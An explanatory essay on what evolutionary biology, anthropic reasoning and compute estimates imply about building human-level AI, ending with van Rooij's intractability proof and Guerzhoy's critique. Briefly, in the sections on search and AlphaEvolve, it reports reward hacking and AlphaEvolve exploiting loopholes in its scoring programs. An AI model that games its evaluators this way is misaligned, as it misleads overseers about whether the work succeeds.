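Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely under SSA, while tails is a hundred times more likely under SIA. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 100/101 under SSA, with all the people in the reference class, and to 1/2 under SIA.

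Both assumptions have problems. SSA depends on a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. SIA can overwhelm almost any evidence. If biologists in the trillion-planet example found evidence that favoured the pessimistic hypothesis by a million to one, SIA would still favour the optimistic one by a thousand to one. SIA also implies that if you think there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that it does.

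SIA tends to favour a universe with many civilisations that are slow to arise and rarely spread, rather than one where intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If it were extremely common, another civilisation might have colonised Earth before people evolved.

In a second article called *The Singularity*, which replies to commentators on the first, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to SIA. But he gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, behind the argument from brain emulation, because of doubts about selection effects and the complexity of evolution. This seems right, because a philosophical assumption that could outweigh a million-to-one finding in biology is a weak basis for predicting what engineers can do. Anyone unwilling to rely on SIA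 has to look for biological evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees that every step necessary for our intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of these steps, or anything similar, also happened in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability isn't very hard to evolve.

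The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, and they can remember, use tools and communicate visually. Moravec's article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* mentions a few controlled experiments that indicated that cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, learn quickly. In *Robots That Rove* he adds that small octopuses can learn to open a container of food. He suggests that giant squid might be as clever as whales, but this was a guess, since people had hardly ever seen one alive.

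Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers quoted by the economist Brad DeLong say that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. The circuits that birds and mammals use for complex thought look very similar in adults, but they develop in different parts of the brain and in a different order, which suggests that they evolved separately. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

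Evidence from these animals makes it much less plausible that the jump from a worm's nervous system to memory and tool use took a freak accident, because such an accident is unlikely to have happened separately in several lineages. In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman lists three possibilities that remain under SSA. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. There may be a very unlikely step between the abilities of a crow or chimpanzee and our own. Or our wormlike ancestor may, by great luck, have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

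A trait that evolved many times may still have depended on a lucky feature of a common ancestor. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages and vary widely, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of those animals already had. Some obscure feature of the early nervous system may likewise have helped intelligence evolve. Nervous systems evolved only once, so comparing animals that have them can't show how hard that step was.

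The step from crow to human is harder to assess. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online essay, describes one way it could have been very unlikely. Our ancestors may have had a crude rule of thumb that worked in a narrow range of cases, until a far better mechanism appeared by chance and replaced it. Ordinary selection could then have improved the rest of the brain around it. The lack of other living species at our level may be only weak evidence that the step was unlikely, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and biologists still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals extinct. Most civilisations might therefore find no equals on their own planet even if human-level intelligence evolved easily.

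An octopus's intelligence may also be a kind that can't grow much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which beats people at chess but would be a poor starting point for a general intelligence.

It matters a great deal to engineers which step in evolution required luck. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, human-like species may be very rare, but this gives no reason to think AI is hard, because engineers don't have to repeat those steps. Luck in the design of the first neurons would be more worrying, because artificial neurons might then lack something important. But language models already write programs and prove theorems with very simplified artificial neurons, so that worry now applies mainly to abilities the models still lack. Luck in the step from chimpanzee to human would be the most worrying, and the animals provide no evidence against it.

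### The timing of evolutionary steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence had taken about as long to evolve, within a factor of two or so, as the Sun's expected lifetime. He thought this was a strange coincidence, because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection with how long a star burns. If intelligence normally evolved much faster, we should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. But if it normally takes far longer than a planet remains habitable, only a few lucky planets have observers, and those observers typically arrive late. Carter concluded that this was the most likely explanation, and that intelligence is rare.

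He attributed the long wait to hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change that is necessary for intelligence and would, on average, take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Assume that a hard step has the same small chance of happening each year. If we know that it did happen within the lifetime, it is about equally likely to have happened at any point in it. Similarly, $n$ hard steps that all happened, in a fixed order, fall like $n$ random dates that somebody has sorted. These dates divide a lifetime of length $T$ into $n+1$ gaps, so the average time left after the last step is

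$$\frac{T}{n+1}.$$

The chance that all $n$ steps are finished by time $t$ is $(t/T)^n$.

Shulman and Bostrom put Earth's habitable lifetime at about 5.5 billion years, with 1.1 billion still to come. The remaining time matches the average for four hard steps, which is 5.5/5, or 1.1 billion years. The formulas also give the fit for other numbers of steps.

| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance that at least 1.1 billion years are left |
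|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in 10 billion |

So the model practically rules out a history with a hundred hard steps, but four or seven would not be surprising. The result is sensitive to how long Earth is expected to remain habitable. Carter assumed another 5 billion years, until the Sun left its stable phase, and concluded that there were at most one or two hard steps.

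The model limits the number of hard steps but gives almost no information about how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. The locks would normally take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In a typical success, the three hardest locks each took around a quarter or a third of an hour. Replacing one of these three with a lock that normally takes a million years would hardly change the times, because anyone who succeeded must have opened it within the hour. Similarly, we can't tell from the timing of a hard step in our own evolution whether it would normally take 10 billion years or a trillion.

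Shulman and Bostrom's more useful conclusion is that our ancestors are very unlikely to have needed several strokes of great luck after they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. Those 6 million years are a tiny part of Earth's history. If there were four hard steps and the last one has only just happened, the chance that another fell within that period is about 0.4%. Our ancestors could still have needed one such stroke of luck, and it could be exactly the step that AI researchers need to reproduce.

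The calculation also assumes that no step can be undone and that early progress never blocks later progress. Suppose that nervous systems usually evolve quickly, but most kinds prevent better ones from appearing and can't themselves develop into anything like a human brain. Human-level intelligence would then be very rare, but it would appear at the usual time on the planets where it evolved, so we couldn't infer from the timing how hard it was to evolve.

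### The reassessment by Mills and colleagues

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence normally evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why it should have been greatly delayed on Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that it was delayed because the environment couldn't support people or some of their necessary ancestors for most of Earth's history. The journal *Science Advances* published the work in February 2025, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*.

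Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. At first sight these support Carter, because each seems to have happened only once and the gaps between them are fairly even, averaging 0.84 billion years. Five random dates in a lifetime of 5.5 billion years would average about 0.92 billion years apart.

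But a lack of oxygen is another possible explanation for some of these dates. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably had this much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but there was probably too little even for them until about 2.2 billion years ago. If this explanation is right, we evolved late because Earth became suitable late, so our lateness isn't evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

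Mills and colleagues also argue that a step can look unique without being unlikely, sometimes because the other cases have died out. All land plants descend from a complex cell that turned a captured bacterium into the part that carries out photosynthesis. Biologists long believed this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it. In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second. For example, early life may have outcompeted any newer forms, and the oxygen that later organisms released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

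These explanations are plausible, but Mills and colleagues have more evidence for some than for others, and they don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Researchers disagree about whether a lack of oxygen delayed the first animals, and the first two candidate hard steps happened before there was oxygen in the air, so they need a different explanation. Their alternative also requires that the rise in oxygen was likely. If it wasn't, a version of the hard-steps model could still be true, in which the unlikely step was geological rather than biological. That would matter for the search for alien life, but it wouldn't be a reason to think human-level intelligence is hard to build.

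The oxygen record doesn't rule out a lucky final step either. Suppose that human-like life became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another billion years. The chance of having so much time left would be 29% if that period contained one hard step, 8% if it contained two, and about 0.2% if it contained five. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that built-in delays, such as waiting for oxygen, tighten the limit on the number of hard steps. So the reassessment removes Carter's main reason for believing that intelligence is hard to evolve, and makes it less likely that a long series of lucky steps was needed after human-like life became possible.

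### Whether people could build it

Even if intelligence evolved fairly easily, engineers might be unable to build it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument therefore needs a premise about what engineers can do, and that support for this premise has to come from outside evolutionary biology. If the premise is so strong that it implies engineers could solve problems that are extremely hard for evolution, it no longer matters how easily intelligence evolved.

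Moravec relied on the record of engineering, which was already far ahead of evolution in some areas, and he expected it to catch up in the others. One objection is that nobody can build a robot that survives and reproduces in the wild, which even simple organisms do. Evolution's success therefore doesn't guarantee that people can match one of its products within any particular time.

The usual reply is that engineers don't need to reproduce the whole animal. An aeroplane can fly without being able to heal its wings or reproduce. Similarly, an AI can run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, which may have been a large part of evolution's work. This reply depends on whether intelligence can be separated from the rest of the animal, as flight can. Language models are evidence that much of it can, since they do a great deal of intellectual work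 without a body or a metabolism. It is less clear whether the same is true of learning continually from experience, which every animal with a brain has had to do to stay alive.

Another objection is that evolution acted on enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, in a real world that nobody had to simulate. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued that this history may be too complex to repeat artificially. Chalmers replied that nobody has to repeat it, because a similar process could reach intelligence by a different route.

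Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution was a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Much of the selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change will improve. An engineer could avoid most of this waste by testing candidates directly on reasoning, with problems that gradually become harder.

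With this change, the search would take much less computation, but it would also become open to reward hacking. Evolution never faced that problem because leaving descendants wasn't a stand-in for anything else. Engineers can therefore search on a much smaller scale than the biosphere only to the extent that their tests measure what they want.

The selection effect makes the objection about the testing ground more serious. Repeating evolution would take about ten biospheres on average if intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten, and about ten billion if it evolves on one in ten billion. We would see only the planet that succeeded, so we would badly underestimate how much searching it took.

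### Whether it would be soon

The evolutionary argument is weakest as evidence of when human-level AI will be built. Half a century ago, Moravec expected success "in short order". In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Both accepted the evolutionary argument, so something else must explain why their estimates differed. Chalmers based his partly on the history of AI, which suggested to him that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than building faster computers.

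*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, raises a similar objection. It expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times as much as Moravec considered necessary. The note also suggests that computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Evolution shows that a search once found a suitable design, but it doesn't show how soon people will find one, so it can't settle this dispute.

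The comparison with flight is more useful here, because engines' power for their weight could be measured. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* says historical data on engines show that people could have correctly forecast when they would fly from the date on which engines would match bird muscle on this measure. The essay is answering the objection that this date is no help in forecasting human flight, because evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds.

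This is a single example chosen with hindsight, but it shows what a forecast based on evolution would need. People already understood a good deal about wings but lacked sufficient engine power. The equivalent for AI would be computation, and the forecast would work only if researchers already had methods that could produce intelligence given enough of it. Whether human-level AI is close therefore depends on how much computation such a search takes, and on how much less gradient descent needs than evolution did.

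## How evolutionary search compares with machine learning in cost and power

The computation evolution used can't be measured directly, so researchers estimate how much it would take to simulate the nervous systems of all the animals that natural selection acted on. They usually start with the first neurons, assuming that engineers can skip the three billion years of life before that.

### Counting neurons

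Shulman and Bostrom assumed that 10^19 insects are alive at any time and that each has 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This is a high estimate, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons, and assumed that this many had existed for a billion years.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (FLOP) per simulated second, and a realistic model of the neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times as many as the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons as single units could need a thousandth as many as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations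 per second to replay the billion years of evolution in one year.

The lower of these figures doesn't follow from the inputs. The lowest option is one operation per neuron per second, and running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 10^34 operations per second. Both figures are also rates, so we have to multiply them by the roughly 30 million seconds in a year to get a total. With both changes, the range is about 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP.

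Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the total directly in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credited with 10^4 operations per second. She put the average population at 10^21 and the time since the first neurons at 10^16 seconds:

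$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The multiplication is right, though the inputs are rough. Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is nearly 2 × 10^16 seconds, so rounding that to 10^16 halves the answer. Estimates of the number of nematodes run from 10^20 to 10^22, which would put the total between 10^40 and 10^42. Large brains matter less than one might expect, since seven billion people, at 10^15 operations per second each, perform 7 × 10^24 between them, slightly less than the nematodes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives the evolutionary figure as 10^45, but her own calculation gives 10^41.

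Cotra's total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but this is weak confirmation. The two estimates agree only if Shulman and Bostrom assume that simulating each neuron takes one operation per second. With the realistic electrical model, their total would be about a million times larger.

### The gap to present training runs

The largest published estimate for training a single model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 200 trillion times that. If training computation grew fivefold every year, it would reach Cotra's figure in about 20 years. It would take about 26 years if computation grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

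These numbers show the size of the gap, but they aren't a forecast. Current AI chips perform about 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would need 10^29 joules, over a hundred million times the energy humanity uses in a year. Companies couldn't reach 10^41 operations by building more of the same data centres. Cotra didn't expect them to, and she gave the evolutionary estimate a weight of only 10%, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report.

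### What the estimate leaves out

Sempere objects that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so simulating the neurons also requires simulating the animal's surroundings. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, but suggests the game Minecraft, which takes about 500 billion operations per second, as an example of one that needs little computation.

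Running one copy of Minecraft for 10^16 seconds would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible beside the 10^41 FLOP needed for the brains. But one copy could not hold 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own copy, the environments would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times as much as the brains. The compute needed for the environment therefore depends almost entirely on how many animals can share each copy.

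In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentoring programme, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms of Cotra's figure and described how much each would change it.

| Change to the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Add one simple simulated world | Still about 10^41 FLOP |
| Simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10^60 FLOP |
| Count the energy available instead of the neurons, and assume the most efficient computation physics allows | 10^45 FLOP |
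| Allow for the chance that most planets fail to produce intelligence | Up to 10^47 FLOP |
| Allow for evolution being an inefficient search | Lower, by an unknown amount |

They also recalculated the energy-based estimate using the human body's efficiency instead of the physical limit. This gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP, which they offer as an upper bound. Using the brain's efficiency gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP.

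It is hard to accept either number as an upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt describe their starting point as all the energy that Earth receives from the Sun, which comes to about 5 × 10^33 joules over a billion years. A brain performing 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts could turn this much energy into roughly 3 × 10^47 operations. The figure of 6 × 10^40 therefore requires counting less than a millionth of the sunlight. That could be reasonable, because nervous systems use very little of it, but the result then depends on an estimate of how little they use.

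Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need to simulate a physically realistic Earth. They think direct tests of reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and could take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life. They can't say whether avoiding evolution's waste would cut the computation engineers need by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Those possibilities lead to very different conclusions. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would leave the search far too expensive to run. Saving a little over 14 would reduce it to the size of a past training run. Saving 25 would leave 10^16 operations, which a single modern chip can perform in about ten seconds. Nobody has evolved a human-level mind with so little computation, so the largest saving is either unavailable or requires knowledge that people don't have. The estimate of evolution's computation is therefore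 a poor guide to how much engineers need, even if 10^41 is exactly right.

### The engineers or the training run?

Evolution may also be the wrong process to compare with machine learning, since a person learns to read, reason and do a job within one lifetime. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* gives Cotra's estimate that a brain performs 10^24 operations in about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, at 10^15 operations per second. The largest training runs have already used about 500 times as many. If training a model corresponds to growing up, companies passed the necessary amount of computation years ago, but if it corresponds to evolution, they are 14 orders of magnitude short.

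Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of just 5%, after raising it to 10^28 FLOP. As Epoch AI explains, things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The unadjusted figure also implied that developers of the time were already close to transformative AI, which didn't seem true.

Steven Byrnes nevertheless thinks a human lifetime is the right comparison. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he breaks the comparison with evolution into three claims: that an automated search finds the intelligent algorithm, that this search does most of the design work, and that the algorithm can then think and learn without the search. All three were true of evolution and the human brain, but Byrnes expects at most two to be true of AGI.

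He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write to train a model. Learning during a lifetime then corresponds to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Evolution has no counterpart in the computer, because engineers design the code, as evolution shaped the genome.

His main evidence is the history of technology. People designed the aeroplane rather than breeding flying machines over thousands of generations. They also designed every well-known learning algorithm, including convolutional networks and temporal difference learning. Automated search has mostly adjusted a few settings in algorithms that people designed.

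Byrnes's explanation is that automated search works best for programs that take little computing power to run and are too complicated to write by hand. One example is a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A computer can run it thousands of times a second, and nobody could list everything a truck might look like. Testing a learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks on a supercomputer, but the principles behind it are fairly simple.

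The argument is good evidence about who will write the learning algorithm, but it doesn't settle how long that will take, since Byrnes believes the right algorithm is still undiscovered. He also thinks a system has to learn while it works on a problem, so that it can use what it learned in the first half during the second. He cited GPT-3 as a model that couldn't do this. Later models get some of the same effect by writing out long chains of reasoning and building on them.

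Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects to the comparison for a different reason in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He argues against the idea that AI will suddenly leap ahead because human abilities did. He points out that in most species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the mix of genes carries over. Assuming a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.

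Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Pope calculates that even if only a ten-thousandth of it survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so quickly. AI developers have no similar gain to make, because they put most of their computation into one large model and keep it. They don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result to make one small change to the design.

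Pope was writing about sudden leaps, but his argument also suggests that evolution retained far less than the figure of 10^41 FLOP implies. Nearly all of those operations went into individual lives, and what was learned in them was lost. The genome holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, so evolution used more than 10^31 operations for each bit it kept, tens of thousands of times as many as the largest training run used in total. A learner that keeps its results needn't use nearly as much compute per bit.

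The lifetime figure, however, leaves out the evolution that designed the brain a child starts with. A neural network starts with random parameters and whatever its engineers have built in. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, compares the published papers and software of machine learning to a lineage, in which some network designs and training methods survive and others die out. On this view, research plays the role of evolution, and the resources it uses include those used in every failed experiment as well as the final run.

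Hannun's comparison seems more accurate than treating the training run as either evolution or childhood. Researchers supply the learning algorithm, and training has to provide both what a child learns and some of what a child is born with. A developer could therefore need many more than 10^24 operations but far fewer than 10^41. The number depends on how good the learning algorithm is, which neither biological figure measures.

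### Selection with informed proposals

In 2021, Hannun reported that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning systems. He thought developers should invest more in them, since most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution. Progress since then has come mainly from replacing random mutations with changes generated by a language model.

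Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves computer programs in this way. A language model reads a program, along with some earlier versions and their scores, and proposes a change. Another program runs the new version and scores it. The system keeps a varied collection of good versions and picks parents from it for the next round.

Suppose an improvement requires five particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Random mutation would need about 3 × 10^23 attempts on average to find it, while a language model that gives each correct token a 10% chance would need about 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how informed proposals could reduce the number of attempts by 18 orders of magnitude without any change in how selection works.

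AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49 when applied twice. Anyone can check the new method algebraically. DeepMind reported that, on about 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known answer roughly 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It did worse on test problems when the researchers removed the evolutionary part and repeatedly asked the language model to improve the original program, so selection also contributed to its performance.

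Later that year, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They found it useful, but also very good at finding loopholes in the programs that scored its answers. The company Sakana AI reported that its similar system, ShinkaEvolve, found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after only about 150 proposals.

These systems need a program that can score each attempt, so they do the kind of work at which proponents of the middle view already expect success. They also draw on a huge amount of human-written code and mathematics to propose attempts. They show that selection can take little compute when the variations are well chosen, but in evolution nobody chose the variations.

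### Training a model without gradients

Evolution strategies are closer to the blind process, because they change a network's parameters at random. In each round, the procedure makes $N$ copies of the parameters $\theta$, adds a different random disturbance $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to each copy, and measures its score $R_i$. It then moves the original towards the disturbances that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

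Here $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\sigma$ the size of the disturbances. The sum estimates a gradient, which the procedure never computes directly. Averaged over many disturbances, it points in the direction that raises the expected score of a slightly disturbed model.

Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters by this method, using only 30 disturbed copies per round. This is surprising because in a space with a billion dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a few disturbances should give very little information about how to change the parameters. On a puzzle that involves making a target number from given numbers, the models did better than with the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried.

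One likely explanation is that pretraining had already given the model the relevant skills. Many changes to its parameters could then make it use those skills more often, and 30 random tries may be enough to find some. The result is good evidence that selection can adjust a capable model, but it doesn't show that selection could have produced that model from random parameters, which would be the fairer comparison with evolution.

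### What evolution can learn in principle

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours natural selection could produce in a reasonable time, however well the details worked out. In his model of evolvability, from the 2000s, each situation $x$ has an ideal response $f(x)$, which is either 1 or −1. An organism with the genome $r$ gives the response $r(x)$, and its fitness is

$$\mathrm{Perf}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\,r(x)\big].$$

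An organism's fitness is 1 if it always responds ideally and 0 if it is right half the time. In each generation, a limited number of mutants appear. If some are clearly fitter than the parent, one of them takes over. Otherwise, a mutant of about equal fitness does. A set of behaviours is evolvable if this process gets close to whichever of them is ideal, from any starting point, and the number of generations and mutants grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

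Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable sets are exactly those that a restricted type of learning algorithm can learn. Such an algorithm can only choose a function $g$ and obtain the approximate value of $\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)g(x)]$, the correlation between $g$ and the ideal response $f$, and has no access to individual examples. These algorithms can learn any evolvable set because selection depends only on fitness, which is a correlation of this kind. For the converse, Feldman showed how to encode any such algorithm in genomes and mutations so that selection carries it out.

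The restriction matters, for example, when a situation consists of 100 random bits and the ideal response depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. Someone who can see individual examples can write each one as an equation and solve for the subset after a little over 100 examples. But every wrong guess at the subset gives the right response exactly half the time, so its fitness is zero, even if it differs from the correct subset by one bit. Selection therefore can't favour closer guesses, and the search has to find the correct subset by chance among about 10^30 possibilities.

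It would be wrong to conclude that gradient descent is free of this limit. For a model $g_\theta$ trained to reduce its average squared error, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g_\theta-f)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[g_\theta\nabla_\theta g_\theta]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta].$$

Only the last term involves the ideal response, and it is a list of correlations, one for each parameter. If gradient descent can measure these only approximately, as when it averages over a large batch of examples, it learns from the same sort of information as selection and also fails on hidden subsets. One calculation gives it the effect of changing every parameter, which selection would have to discover by testing mutants. So in this setting gradient descent needs much less computation than evolution, but is not more powerful in principle. Training on individual examples with enough numerical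 precision can overcome this limit, though only with very unusual networks.

Valiant's model also limits only what selection can build directly. People can find the hidden subset because evolution produced brains that can learn algebra. A search that can't solve a problem directly can therefore still produce a learner that solves it. This may be the most useful lesson machine learning can take from evolution, and applying it doesn't require imitating how evolution worked.

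### The claim that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues argued for a much stronger limit. They claimed that creating human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computation required would grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough.

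They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation $s$ with what a person did in it. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the requirement as

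$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big] \ \ge\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

$B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set that would be human-like in situation $s$, and $D_n$ is the distribution of situations of size $n$. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than one over some power of $n$. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only a little better. Her learning method doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if she can't meet such a low standard, nobody can build real human-level AI this way.

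The proof uses a problem about a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists.

Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could give it the labelled examples as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the program it produced on new examples. If the program beat chance, a short predictor would have to exist. If it didn't, even after repeated runs, there would almost certainly be no short predictor. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, so Ingenia can't have such a method unless that problem is easier than nearly everyone believes.

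### Guerzhoy's criticism

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the examples in Hirahara's problem needn't have anything to do with people. The proof works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. But it was supposed to learn human behaviour, one particular distribution with a lot of structure. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's examples.

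To show the flaw in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to label these photographs, which they have been doing since 2012. Someone could reply that this problem may really be intractable and engineers were lucky, so Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, telling dark images from light ones, which is certainly easy to learn.

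Van Rooij and colleagues proved, on his account, that no method can efficiently learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. A particular pattern may still be easy to learn. For example, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general but easy when each condition mentions at most two variables.

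The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. This restriction is the obvious reply to Guerzhoy, who reports that van Rooij and colleagues treat it as significant. But it still allows distributions that no human population would produce, such as ones full of ungrammatical nonsense, as well as the output of codes designed to be unbreakable.

A better defence would be that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour includes some of these hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory, so they usually write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier problem. The algorithms people run may also be ones for which code already exists. Finally, Guerzhoy argues that if the training data leaves out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, no learner can predict the result, but that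 this isn't an interesting limit on AI.

Another, simpler reply is that people can't do this either. Someone who sees only coded messages can't work out the key, so the same failure wouldn't put a machine below human level. Human-level intelligence requires the ability to follow an algorithm one has been taught, not the ability to guess it from its outputs.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he thinks a better proof might be possible. It would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to show what makes it hard to learn, and account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner that make some patterns easier for it to find. Convolutional networks learn to recognise images easily because their design suits images. Perhaps nobody will ever discover a design that suits human behaviour equally well, but as far as Guerzhoy knows,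 nobody has proved this.

### Does evolution refute the proof?

Evolution's success doesn't directly contradict the theorem. Natural selection never had examples of human behaviour to learn from, so it wasn't doing what Ingenia has to do. The theorem is about how the computation needed grows as problems get larger, and a success at one size is compatible with any rate of growth. The selection effect may also make Earth an unrepresentative example.

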